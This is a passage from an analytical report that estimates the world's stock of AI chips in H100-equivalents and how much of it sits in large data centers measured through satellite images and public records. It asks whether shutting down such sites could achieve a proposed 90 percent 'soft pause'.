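The estimate of 53 million is almost certainly too high. It assumes that growth continued through 2026 at its average pace since 2022, but newer data show that growth slowed. The slower rate accounts for most of the gap between 53 million and the site-based figure. A little more comes from timing, because the growth calculations run to the end of December and the site count stops at the beginning of that month. The installation lag or the conversion from megawatts could easily account for the rest. A total of 36 million, the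 middle of the site-based range, corresponds to a lag of about four months.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates its coverage by comparing the measured sites with its own chip sales total. Dividing by that coverage mostly gives back the same total, so the check could reveal a bad conversion or a strange choice of lag, but not a mistake in the sales figures.

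Huang's disclosure is a better test because it came from the seller. Factory output provides another test, since almost all advanced AI chips go through TSMC and need fast memory from one of three main suppliers. Epoch AI estimates the world supply of wafers, advanced packaging and memory, and how much of each the chips in its database would have used. If those chips needed more than factories could produce, the sales estimate would be too high. This puts an upper limit on the total but is a weaker check on whether the total is too low, because some wafers and memory go into other products.

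### What the total leaves out

Most omissions make the total too small and the share in large sites too big. Epoch AI thinks the AI chips it doesn't track probably provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they provided 10 percent, the operating stock would be 40 million instead of 36 million, and the measured sites' share would fall from 46 to 41 percent.

Meta's own MTIA chips are a small part of that. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands, but most were probably early models much weaker than an H100. Half a million of them at a quarter of an H100 each would add 125,000 H100e and lower the share by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Microsoft has revealed little about its Maia chips, but Epoch AI judges that Meta and Microsoft each produce far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. Intel hoped to sell up to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips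 in 2025, each worth about one H100. Selling that many would have lowered the share by only about a third of a percentage point, and Intel probably fell well short, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory that year.

Custom chips could soon become a larger omission. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Most of the custom-chip portion of that revenue probably still comes from TPUs, which Epoch AI counts. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Meta's custom chips are ramping up too.

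Some of the chips missing from this total may still be counted in the compute measured at data centers. Epoch AI often has to guess which chips a site contains, so it could count a Meta building full of MTIA chips as if it held Nvidia GPUs.

The output of the smaller Chinese designers is harder to estimate. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 710,000 H100e. If all the untracked Chinese companies together had matched that, the world total would rise by 2 percent and the share would fall by one percentage point. China's total would rise by a much larger percentage. Smuggled Nvidia chips don't change the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes them.

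The database omits older chips, beginning in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for several other designers, but this has little effect on the share. Nvidia's installed computing power has grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so the chips it sold before 2022 probably amount to about 200,000 H100e. Adding these chips, and an equal amount for the other designers' missing years, would lower the share by half a percentage point. Many of these chips have also been retired, which makes the effect smaller still.

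Gaming GPUs would be the largest addition after the untracked AI chips. Nearly 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from data centers. If the remaining revenue represented as much computing power per dollar, including it would add about 7 percent to the world total and lower the share held in large identifiable data centers to 43 percent. Gaming cards do more arithmetic per dollar than data center GPUs, so the true effect could be larger. But they are badly suited to large AI jobs, and Buterin's soft pause would exempt consumer hardware, so an estimate used to test that proposal should exclude them.

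### If the total is a third higher or lower

None of these omissions is likely to change the total by a third on its own, but errors in both the lag and the price of Nvidia's chips might. The table keeps the compute in the measured sites at 16.6 million H100e (46 percent of 36 million) and changes only the world total. The last column shows how much more compute a government would have to find to make a 90 percent cut after shutting down every measured site. The share in large sites alone is slightly lower in each row.

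| World operating stock (H100e) | Share in measured sites | Compute elsewhere (H100e) | Still to find for a 90 percent cut (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million (a third lower) | 69% | 7.4 million | 5.0 million |
| 36 million | 46% | 19.4 million | 15.8 million |
| 48 million (a third higher) | 35% | 31.4 million | 26.6 million |

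## Finding and measuring the large sites

The share is the total compute at the large sites divided by the world total. Epoch AI estimates the compute at these sites one data center at a time. It finds a site, estimates its power from equipment outside the building, infers its chips from the owner and the date, and converts the chips to H100e.

### Finding a site

Most discoveries start with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. Stargate Abilene was already in Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters, and the data provider Aterio reported Google's Goodnight site in Texas.

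When a tip names only a city or county, researchers search satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land and large new buildings. In Madison County, Mississippi, where the New York Times had reported new Amazon data centers, Epoch AI found a big clearing with several long buildings. It identified them as Amazon's by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. If the images are inconclusive, researchers use AI tools to search for documents such as permit applications, which often give the exact address.

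Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites but accepts smaller ones outside the United States so that its database isn't almost entirely American. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A company that fills an older building with new AI chips can therefore have a lot of compute that the database omits.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so researchers look for its cooling units, backup generators and substation. The cooling units have fans on top, and the generators are plain rectangular boxes in a row. The substation looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, though in China it is often inside its own building.

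A building with all three signs is probably a data center. Any one sign alone is weak evidence, since a factory also needs cooling and a nearby substation may serve another customer.

### From fans to megawatts

The cooling equipment is useful for measurement because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

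IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. A satellite picture shows seven cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, and each has two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch AI's model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies:

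144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures for cooling capacity differ by less than 1 percent, but converting cooling capacity to IT power is less certain. The cooling overhead should be between 1 and the site's peak power usage effectiveness, which is 1.2 by default for Google. That range would give the building 175 to 210 MW of IT power, yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building.

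Google has probably installed much more cooling than the computers need. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives the same 79 MW for each of three similar buildings in Iowa, which also have seven cooling towers each. One of them has 34 backup generators. At a peak power usage effectiveness of 1.2, 79 MW of IT power means 95 MW of facility power, or 2.8 MW per generator, which is an ordinary size for a large diesel unit. The 79 MW figure may therefore come from generator data, with the towers used as a looser check. An estimate based on the fans alone would have been more than twice the Omaha site's listed power.

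Estimating a site's size from its generators can also be misleading. Owners often install enough to run the whole site, but some install far fewer, which Epoch AI finds is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

### From megawatts to chips

Most owners don't say which chips are in a building. Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, assuming that a chip starts running about three months after its sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. The number of chips is then:

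Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

For chips other than Nvidia's, the overhead is the factor of 1.74 from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

The third building at Omaha, which probably opened in June 2026, is an example of the calculation. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the Lake Mariner site in New York has 125,600 TPUv7s on 210 MW, or about 1,670 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, the Omaha building's 79 MW would run about 47,000 TPUv7s, which are equivalent to about 110,000 H100e at 2.33 H100e each. By Epoch AI's own figures, the building has 111,000.

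The first building at Omaha has the same 79 MW but only about 40,000 H100e, because it opened in April 2024 with older TPUs. The second, which opened that November, has about 48,000. If Google has since replaced the chips in either building, the estimate is too low, and satellite images would be unlikely to show the change.

Sometimes the number of chips is public and the power isn't. The calculation then runs the other way:

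IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 covers networking and other equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often.

### Deciding when a building is running

A finished building may not have its chips yet, so researchers look for signs that construction workers have left and that the cooling has started. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* concluded that the first building was running in September 2025, based partly on the many cars neatly parked beside it. The second building still had trucks and construction equipment around it.

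Epoch AI looked for colored smears on the cooling fans at Huawei's Horinger campus in China. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves a colored smear in the image. Water vapor is another sign that cooling equipment is running. In January 2026, vapor was rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two buildings in Council Bluffs, and Epoch AI took this to mean that the buildings were running close to full capacity. That conclusion may be too strong, because vapor shows that a tower is in use but not how heavily, and these towers appear to have spare capacity.

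When there is no recent picture of a building, the date it started running is a projection. The database counts the last two of Abilene's eight buildings as running since November 1, 2026, because earlier buildings took about seven months to start running from a similar stage of construction. Oracle gave no date for them on its September earnings call. Together the two buildings hold about 255,000 H100e, a quarter of the site's total.

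### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 100 MW would therefore usually have between 71 and 140 MW. Among 99 sites, about 20 should be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Where other evidence was available, the cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it.

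Estimates of compute are less accurate than estimates of power, since they also require a guess about the chips. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for the record-setting sites and 1.5 for the rest, which it researches less. For example, in November 2026, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed the campus was full of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips but now thinks it has a mix of four types, including Nvidia's weak H20.

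Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI estimated its power from six sources, including company statements and Epoch's own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would need 1,176 MW, just under the 1,200 MW that the site's two substations can carry together. On the September call, an Oracle executive said that six buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same figure that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Oracle and Crusoe may both have been quoting the design, so the match doesn't prove that each building can draw exactly 103 MW.

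The timing at Abilene was harder to estimate than the power. In April 2026, Epoch AI had listed four buildings as running since the start of the month when a post by Oracle implied that only two were. For three weeks, the estimate for the site was about twice the true figure.

The worst published mistake concerns Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI first mistook the site's air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for the same fans. As a result, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Epoch AI's later figure for the first phase is about 450,000 H100e, which would need around 370 MW at the same power per H100e as Microsoft's similar site in Atlanta. If the two figures describe the same buildings, the 1.5 GW estimate was about four times too high. The error was easy to catch because it was so large, but a 50 percent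 error might have gone unnoticed.

Even correctly identifying a building's equipment may not show what the building is for. Epoch AI had counted five older data centers near Meta's Prometheus site as part of it because it thought Meta had installed 129,000 H100s in them. In April 2026, an industry expert said that the H100s were not in those data centers and that a tent-like building at the site was not for AI. Removing these buildings cut the projected total for Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The H100s still exist, presumably in other Meta buildings.

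### From 15 to 46 percent

The measured share of the world's AI compute tripled in about a year. The table's stock figures for September and December 2026 are extrapolations, and the measured compute in those rows is coverage multiplied by stock.

| Date | Sites | Measured compute (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million | 15 million | about 15% |
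| March 31, 2026 | not stated | 5.2 million | 20.2 million | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | about 13 million | about 30 million | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 | about 16.6 million | about 36 million | 46% |

Construction at the original sites explains only a small part of the rise. Five of the 13 sites (New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and Microsoft's Atlanta site) had a combined compute of about 1.2 million H100e in late 2025, which roughly quadrupled over the next year. But the world stock more than doubled over the same period, so their share rose by only about five percentage points. Most of the rest of the rise probably came from sites that weren't on the first list because they hadn't been found or weren't running yet.

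Coverage has risen more slowly since September. Epoch AI added a net 13 sites in eleven weeks, but coverage rose only two percentage points. The world stock was growing so fast that Epoch had to add more than 2.5 million H100e just to keep coverage at 44 percent. If Epoch stopped updating the list, coverage would fall as the world stock grew.

### Why the range is 30 to 79 percent

Random errors at individual sites cannot explain the width of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for December, which runs from 30 to 79 percent. If each estimate of a site's compute were usually within a factor of 1.5 and the errors were independent, the sum of 99 such estimates would probably be off by less than 10 percent.

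Errors that affect many sites at once don't cancel in this way. If servers and networking use less power than the factor of 1.74 implies, every site whose estimate relies on it has more chips than the database lists. If Google puts its newest TPUs into buildings that researchers haven't found, the estimates for its known buildings are all too high. The world total is also uncertain, mainly because of chip prices and the delay between sale and operation.

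Moderate errors in both numbers can produce the whole range. If the measured compute were 20 percent higher than estimated and the world stock 30 percent lower, coverage would be 79 percent. If the measured compute were 20 percent lower and the stock 23 percent higher, coverage would be 30 percent. The range extends further above 46 percent than below it because coverage is the measured compute divided by the world stock.

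To cut the world's AI compute by 90 percent, a government that had shut down every measured site would still need to find another 11 percent of the total if those sites held 79 percent, or another 60 percent if they held 30 percent.

### Coverage is what researchers have found so far

When the database opened, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI as saying of the sites in the database that "this subset is an estimated 15% of AI compute" delivered worldwide. TechSpot drew on the same interview but mistakenly applied the figure to unreported sites. It described facilities too obscure for anyone to have reported, then wrote that "this hidden subset" accounted for roughly 15 percent.

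According to Epoch AI's announcement, the 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e delivered. In November 2025, that was 75 percentage points short of the share needed for a 90 percent cut. TechSpot's version is wrong, and would mean that researchers had already found 85 percent of the world's AI compute, almost enough for such a cut.

Compute outside the database isn't necessarily hidden. Much of the other 54 percent is in places that nobody has tried to measure yet, including some very large ones. A Meta data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, had 180 MW of IT power by November 2024, and the QTS Richmond 1 site in Virginia had 238 MW by November 2025. Epoch AI's data included neither site in June 2026 but had both in September. Both had been running in the United States, where public records are relatively good, and the developer QTS had web pages about them.

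Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so probably few unlisted sites are as big as the largest known ones. It still thinks its list is likely to be missing at least one site that was once the largest, perhaps outside the United States.

### A test of satellite pictures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites to see how much outsiders can learn from satellite pictures alone. It was written by a trained image analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database.

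The first was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a picture taken the day before confirmed this. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But a picture taken 18 days before that announcement showed that the foundations weren't finished, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said that an initial phase would be complete in December 2026.

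The second was Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about as large as the bigger one, which suggested that it could also supply about 150 MW, and this matched the utility's plans. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also exposed a violation, showing 35 gas turbines at a site with permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and by October a satellite image showed 12. Power estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW.

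The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown. The study doesn't test discovery, since the author knew where both sites were. Its evidence is therefore more relevant to checking that a declared site has stopped growing than to finding an undeclared one.

It also describes practical obstacles. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution picture can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, a serious expense for a research group but a trivial one for a government. Ordinary pictures don't show whether the computers inside are running, but heat measurements might. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, measures heat in patches as small as 3.5 meters across. The study suggests this is fine enough to pick out buildings and other equipment,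 but didn't try it.

### What public methods miss

Amazon's standard buildings are the clearest gap among large sites, because they lack the visible fans that the cooling model needs. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies put more power into each cabinet, but existing buildings will still be hard to measure from above.

Data centers below 100 MW are harder to find. They get less news coverage and may occupy part of an office or industrial building, with none of the usual equipment in view. Older data centers refitted for AI are also hard to find, as with Meta's 129,000 H100s. Companies can also build AI data centers next to ordinary ones, and the two may look alike.

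The evidence is often weaker outside the United States. For Omaha, Epoch AI had a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. For the power of Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, it cites an article in a Substack newsletter. At Horinger, it assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is in use, based on a report about the surrounding district. If the new buildings there are full, they have about a third more compute than Epoch AI estimates.

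Researchers can also measure a site without learning who owns or uses its chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed DayOne Nusajaya, a data center in Malaysia, at 280,000 H100e but named no chip owner or user. In October, it changed the listed chip owner at the VNET site in northern China from VNET to ByteDance and marked the new attribution as speculative.

### Records a government could demand

Researchers already use many official records, but can see only what each local office publishes. A government could demand the same records for every site.

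| Record | What it can show | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality permit | Number and size of generators or gas turbines, sometimes the cooling | Google Omaha |
| State building filing | Address and expected completion date | Abilene |
| Utility disclosure | Capacity of the grid connection | Colossus 1 |
| Minutes of a local development authority | Value and type of equipment | xAI's Atlanta cluster |
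| Local government notice | Official completion of a building | Huawei Horinger |

Grid connection records would probably add the most to a search for large sites. A 100 MW site needs a substation, and the utility has to know the site's address and maximum load before it can supply power. Even sites that start with their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually, according to Epoch AI. A search of utility records for new loads above 100 MW should therefore find nearly every large site, along with some steel mills and chemical plants that inspectors could quickly rule out.

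Some of this information is already public. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for large data centers. The Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image of the substations at Colossus 1. Researchers can't count on every utility to publish such details, but a government with authority over utilities could require them to provide the information.

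However, a site can use more power than its grid connection supplies. Colossus 1 was due to receive 300 MW from the grid by late 2025, but Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 340 MW, excluding cooling. Gas turbines can make up the difference, so a government would need to add their permitted output to the grid connection. The 35 turbines in Memphis show why it should also count the turbines themselves.

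Energy surveys would cover smaller sites. The EU's reporting requirement should already give European governments a list that includes sites far too small for a satellite search to find. In the United States, the Data Center Oversight Act and the Barragán and Beyer bill propose similar surveys.

An energy survey finds buildings and measures their electricity use, but it reveals little about compute unless it also records the number and model of the accelerators. With that information, nobody would have had to guess whether the Wuhu campus had 97,000 H100e or 53,000.

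## How compute is spread across large, medium and small sites

The measured sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, but the share in large sites may differ. Excluding measured sites below 100 MW would lower the figure slightly, while including large sites that are still unmeasured could raise it a lot.

### Four size classes

The most detailed public breakdown is Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's site data from early September 2026. It lists 86 sites, 69 of which had AI chips running, with a total of about 13.9 million H100e. The table sorts these 69 sites by the IT power of the buildings already running and leaves out planned capacity.

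| Operating IT power | Sites | Compute (H100e) | Share of measured compute | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 GW | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 300 MW to 1 GW | 10 | 6.00 million | 43% | 19% |
| 100 to 300 MW | 36 | 6.35 million | 46% | 20% |
| Under 100 MW | 23 | 1.59 million | 11% | 5% |
| All measured sites | 69 | 13.94 million | 100% | 44% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's coverage figure of 44 percent for that month, which implies a world stock of about 32 million H100e, slightly more than the 30 million extrapolated from chip sales.

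Large sites held 89 percent of the measured compute. Fourteen sites held half of the measured compute, and the other 55 held the rest.

By December, two sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, had passed 1 GW. Together they had about 2.3 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world stock. If the other sites that were above 300 MW in September have kept their chips, at least ten sites of that size now hold about 7.1 million H100e, a fifth of the world stock.

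### The largest sites

The next table ranks the ten sites with the most compute in early September. The December figures come from Epoch AI, which names only the current top five.

| Site | IT power, September (MW) | Compute, September (H100e) | Compute, December (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 769,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 910 | 686,000 | 818,000 |
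| Meta Prometheus | 562 | 680,000 | 770,000 |
| Google Pryor (North) | 368 | 637,000 | – |
| Google New Albany | 453 | 551,000 | – |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 421 | 509,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 446,000 | – |
| Google Columbus | 303 | 332,000 | – |
| Google Mesa | 183 | 290,000 | – |

The five largest sites in December had a combined 4.85 million H100e, which was 29 percent of the measured compute and about 13 percent of the world stock. Shutting down all five would therefore leave about 87 percent of the world's AI compute running.

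Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, is the least certain entry near the top. Until late August it had one AI building with about 26,000 H100e. The other 610,000 are in a converted warehouse, which still seemed to lack three cooling towers in a May satellite image. Epoch AI assumed the warehouse would take another three months to open. If it opened later than that, the site drops from fifth place to near the bottom of the list.

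Pryor is an extreme case of a common problem. In the site records, about 1.5 million H100e, a tenth of the total, is in buildings that Epoch AI assumed from earlier evidence had opened in August. Globaia's *The Build-out*, the chart that goes with the data, nevertheless describes everything before the current date as verified. Most of these buildings had probably opened by December, so the assumption affects the September ranking more than the current total.

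### Sites near the boundary

The 89 percent figure depends on which sites exceed 100 MW, and the power estimates are often off by as much as a factor of 1.4. Six of the September sites were estimated at between 100 and 140 MW, and ten at between 71 and 100 MW. Large sites would hold 82 percent of the measured compute if all six were really below the threshold, and 95 percent if all ten were really above it. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, so the true figure is probably closer to 89 percent than to either extreme.

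Defining large sites by compute instead of megawatts makes almost no difference to their share, which would be 90 percent with a threshold of 100,000 H100e. Alibaba's Zhangbei site and an Amazon site in Pennsylvania would no longer count as large, but three efficient Google sites of 77 to 88 MW would.

Rules for combining neighboring sites matter more for the upper size classes. The developer QTS has three neighboring sites near Richmond, Virginia, which Epoch AI lists separately at 238, 180 and 144 MW. Counted as one site, they would have 562 MW and about 600,000 H100e, enough to rank sixth in September. All three already count as large, so merging them wouldn't change the 89 percent figure.

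Counting two clusters at Lake Mariner in New York as one site would have raised the large sites' share by about one percentage point. The data list a 58 MW cluster for the Emirati company G42 and a 42 MW cluster for Anthropic separately, although they are on the same campus and at the same address. Each was a small site in September, but together they met the 100 MW threshold for a large one.

A site's class can also change as its owner adds buildings. Epoch AI expects eight of the 23 small sites to pass 100 MW and eight of the 36 medium ones to pass 300 MW. CoreWeave's campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, had 68 MW in September and should eventually have 400 MW.

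The class totals for December aren't public, so the large sites' share can only be given as a rough range. Measured compute grew by about 2.7 million H100e between early September and early December, and the current top five account for 1.1 million of that. The large sites' share would have fallen to 81 percent if all the rest had been in small sites, or risen to 90 percent if it had all been in large ones. The calculations below therefore keep the September figure of 89 percent.

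### Estimating the share in all large sites

To include the sites that nobody has found, the share can be split into two parts:

Share in large sites = coverage × fraction of found compute in large sites + (1 − coverage) × fraction of unfound compute in large sites

The second fraction is the problem, since it describes places that researchers haven't measured. Suppose that half of the unfound compute is in large sites. With coverage of 46 percent, the calculation is:

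0.46 × 0.89 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.68

So 68 percent of the world's AI compute would be in large sites, with 41 percentage points in sites that have been found and 27 in sites that have not. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions and for both ends of the confidence interval for coverage.

| Coverage | 25% of unfound compute in large sites | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 62% | 79% |
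| 46% | 54% | 68% | 81% |
| 79% | 75% | 80% | 86% |

All nine results are below 90 percent, so under any of them, a government that found and switched off every site above 100 MW would still fall short of the soft pause. With coverage of 46 percent, 91 percent of the unfound compute would have to be in large sites for the total to reach 90 percent. The unfound compute would then be slightly more concentrated in large sites than the compute researchers have found, which is unlikely because they looked for the largest sites first.

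Sites of 50 MW or more held 98 percent of the found compute in September, and every operating site in the data was above 10 MW. A government that lowered its threshold to 10 MW and shut down every site above it would reach 90 percent if those sites held 81 percent of the unfound compute. This is much more plausible than what a higher threshold requires, but the government would have to shut down many more sites.

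### Where the unfound compute probably is

One way to test the three assumptions is to work out how many large sites researchers would have to have missed. About 19.4 million H100e is outside the measured sites. The average site in the 100 to 300 MW class has 176,000 H100e. If missing large sites are about that size, there are roughly:

- 28 of them if they hold 25 percent of the unfound compute
- 55 if they hold 50 percent
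- 83 if they hold 75 percent

The September data had 46 large sites in operation, so the 75 percent assumption would mean that researchers had missed almost two large sites for every one they had found by then. This is hard to believe for the United States, where a new 100 MW load usually produces permits and news stories. It is easier to believe for China, which has only three of the 86 sites in the September data. Globaia attributes the low count to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where compute is being built. All three Chinese sites are above 100 MW but average only about 90,000 H100e, so many such sites would be needed to hold a large part of the missing compute.

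The same test makes the table's combination of 30 percent coverage and 75 percent of unfound compute in large sites especially doubtful. Such low coverage would leave so much more compute unfound that this combination would require more than 130 undiscovered large sites. If coverage really is that low, a big part of the error probably comes from small sites.

The age of the chips also points to smaller sites. About 12 million H100e were running in September 2025, if chips start running three months after they are sold. The sites in the data had 3.3 million (27 percent) of those. Of the roughly 20 million H100e added over the following year, the same sites got 54 percent. The data therefore cover new chips much better than old ones, and about half of the compute unaccounted for in September 2026 had probably been running for at least a year.

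Older chips tend to be in smaller sites. Even among the sites researchers have found, large ones held only 74 percent of the compute in September 2025, compared with 89 percent a year later. The true share for the older stock is presumably lower still, because the search was weighted toward big new buildings. Some owners have since moved or scrapped their old chips, but the stock has grown too fast for this to affect the comparison much.

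Other evidence supports a higher figure. Some large sites, such as Meta's in Hillsboro, entered the data late, and Amazon tends to put many of its hard-to-measure buildings on one campus. The hyperscalers, which own most of the compute, can afford large campuses.

Cloud companies also spread AI chips through their ordinary data centers. At Amazon's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, for example, Epoch AI counts only about 44 percent of the IT power as AI compute, based on the types of computer that Amazon rents out there. The AI part had 213 MW in September, so the site counts as large even if only AI power is included. A cloud campus with 150 MW of IT power and the same mix would have only 66 MW for AI, so whether it counted as large would depend on whether the rule included all IT power or only the AI part.

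The evidence suggests that 25 to 50 percent of the unfound compute is in large sites. With coverage of 46 percent, that puts 54 to 68 percent of the world's AI compute in large sites, and 60 percent is a reasonable single estimate. The remaining 40 percent would be about 14 million H100e in smaller sites, nearly ten times what Colossus 2 has. Finding those smaller sites depends mostly on knowing who bought the chips.

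### The record for a single site

The size of the largest known site has grown at a steady pace, close to the doubling every seven months that Epoch AI found. The table shows the record size at the end of each month in which it changed, using the September site data and the current figure for Colossus 2.

| Month | Largest known site | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 101,000 |
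| November 2024 | Meta-QTS Hillsboro 2 | 124,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| By December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The record rose by a factor of 14.7 in 28 months, doubling every 7.2 months. This matches the published trend despite a different starting point. The published trend began at 80,000 H100e, but the August 2024 estimate for Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, is higher.

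Better chips account for much of the growth in the largest site's compute. Colossus 2 has about 15 times the compute of Papillion, which used 237 MW in August 2024, on five times the power. The record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, the largest site's compute will grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year and its power by about 2.3.

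The compute at the largest site is also growing faster than the world total, doubling about every seven months rather than nine. New Carlisle had 2.5 percent of the world's operating compute in September 2025, when it was the largest site. Colossus 2, now the largest, has 4.1 percent. If both rates hold, the largest site's share would double in a little over two and a half years, but would still be only about 8 percent in mid-2029.

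### Giant sites or more medium ones

The table compares the compute at these sites on September 1 of each year. This gives a broader view than the record, which covers only one site at a time and so can't show where most of the new compute is going.

| Operating IT power | 2025: sites | 2025: compute (H100e) | 2026: sites | 2026: compute (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW to 1 GW | 2 | 0.58 million | 10 | 6.00 million | 10.4 times |
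| 100 to 300 MW | 13 | 1.82 million | 36 | 6.35 million | 3.5 times |
| Under 100 MW | 18 | 0.86 million | 23 | 1.59 million | 1.8 times |
| All | 33 | 3.26 million | 69 | 13.94 million | 4.3 times |

This comparison needs the dated observations for each site. The monthly series in the same file interpolates linearly between observations, even when the first one is land clearing. It therefore lists Google's Waltham Cross site in England at 6,300 H100e in February 2024, a month after clearing began and 19 months before the building opened. Using the series would overstate the September 2025 total by about 40 percent.

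Sites above 300 MW grew fastest by far, though part of that growth came from sites moving up a size class. Google's campuses in New Albany and Columbus, for example, were both medium sites in 2025. Counting only the 36 sites that started running AI chips during the year avoids this problem. Five of them were above 300 MW by September 2026 and together had 3.5 million H100e, while the 17 medium sites had 2.8 million and the 14 small sites had 1.0 million.

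Compute at medium sites also grew quickly, increasing 3.5 times in a year when the world stock grew about 2.6 times. Nine of the 17 new medium sites belong to Meta, and each of Meta's nine has two buildings and 133 to 178 MW. Meta was filling these sites in the same year that it opened Prometheus, which suggests that a company can want both a giant campus and a series of medium ones.

Sites below 100 MW seem to be losing share, but this is the least reliable result in the table. Researchers have searched least for small sites, so the figure of 1.8 times describes only the few clusters that happened to be noticed. Epoch AI's separate database of GPU clusters has more than 500 entries, which suggests there may be many smaller installations.

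Compute is moving into bigger sites, but it is also spreading across more of them. In September 2025, the five largest sites had 36 percent of the compute in the data, and it took eight sites to reach half. A year later, the top five had 28 percent, and it took 14 sites to reach half. The five largest were growing quickly, but their share fell because many other big sites had opened.

Planned construction would shift compute toward the largest sites. If owners build what Epoch AI projects, at least eight of the 86 sites should reach 1 GW by 2030. Those eight would have about 25 million H100e, nearly 40 percent of the projected total for all 86. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would grow from 369 MW to more than 2.2 GW. These projections exaggerate the shift, however, because a gigawatt campus takes years to build and is visible early, while the land for many of the medium sites that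 will open in 2028 hasn't been cleared yet.

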